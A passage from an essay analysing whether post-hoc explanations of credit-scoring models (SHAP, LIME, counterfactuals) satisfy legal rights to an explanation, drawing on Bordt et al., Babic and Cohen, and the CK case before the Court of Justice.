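A bank could still choose counterfactuals that suit its own interests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues distinguish situations in which everyone wants an accurate explanation from those in which the parties' interests conflict. An engineer who uses SHAP to find faults in her own model wants the explanation to be accurate, but a bank that has refused Dana has a reason to prefer one that discourages her from complaining.

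Bordt and colleagues point out that the company usually chooses the model, the explanation method and its settings. Different choices give different explanations, and there is generally no agreed correct answer to compare them with. The company can therefore pick whichever explanation is least likely to cause trouble, without knowingly writing anything false. The applicant cannot detect this from a single explanation. An official with full access to the model could detect it, but could also test the model directly and would hardly need the explanation.

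This is a strong argument against accepting an explanation as proof that a company has behaved well. The Court's rule on trade secrets partly addresses this problem, because an authority or a court can see information that the company withholds from the applicant. However, that normally happens only after someone complains, and a reassuring explanation may discourage people from complaining.

Babic and Cohen make a different objection, which would apply even to an honest company. They call popular post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design", because a second model supplies reasons that may have played no part in the decision. They compare this with other areas of law in which the actual reasons matter. American courts, for instance, may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted, even if its lawyers later think of other good reasons.

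Babic and Cohen add that such explanations are not unique, since LIME's results depend on choices that can't be settled mathematically. Two banks with identical networks could therefore give Dana different advice about what to change. They conclude that lawmakers who want the real reasons should consider requiring interpretable models, and should openly accept that these may sometimes be less accurate.

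Their argument is convincing for a surrogate that nobody has checked, and both the Court's phrase "actually applied" and Regulation B support it. It is weaker for a counterfactual that the bank has run through its own network, because no second model is involved and the counterfactual shows something that the real network does. But it does not describe the network's reasoning, so a lawyer could still argue that it falls short of "the procedure and principles" that the bank applied.

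### Whether a partial explanation is worth having

SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic attempts to connect explainable AI with the law fail. It also reports that Górski considers technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that may satisfy the law without helping the person who receives the explanation.

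The review's finding is about the research, and better research could change it. Górski's charge is more serious, because a company could send every rejected applicant a list of SHAP values and tell regulators that it had complied. That might not be lawful. A list of numbers that Dana cannot interpret is hardly an intelligible explanation, and if nobody has checked the list against the network, the bank does not know whether it describes principles that were actually applied.

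Even an incomplete explanation can help someone contest a decision. Dana does not have to understand the network to notice that the bank has the wrong number of missed payments. In CK's case, the information that Dun & Bradstreet sent her was inadequate and apparently wrong, but it suggested that she had very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. That contradiction gave the Vienna court a reason to doubt the company's account.

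Her case also shows the limits of this reply. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian court ruled in her favour, and the contract was worth 10 euros a month. Few people would pursue a claim for so long. If the company had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she might have had no reason to bring a claim.

A partial explanation is therefore most useful when the applicant can check some of it herself and an authority can check some of it for her. The bank could send Dana the data it held about her, name the factors that made the difference, and list two or three changes it had tested on the real network. She could correct any errors in the data. If the bank also kept a copy of the network and of her application, an authority could run the same tests later and find out whether the bank had told her the truth.
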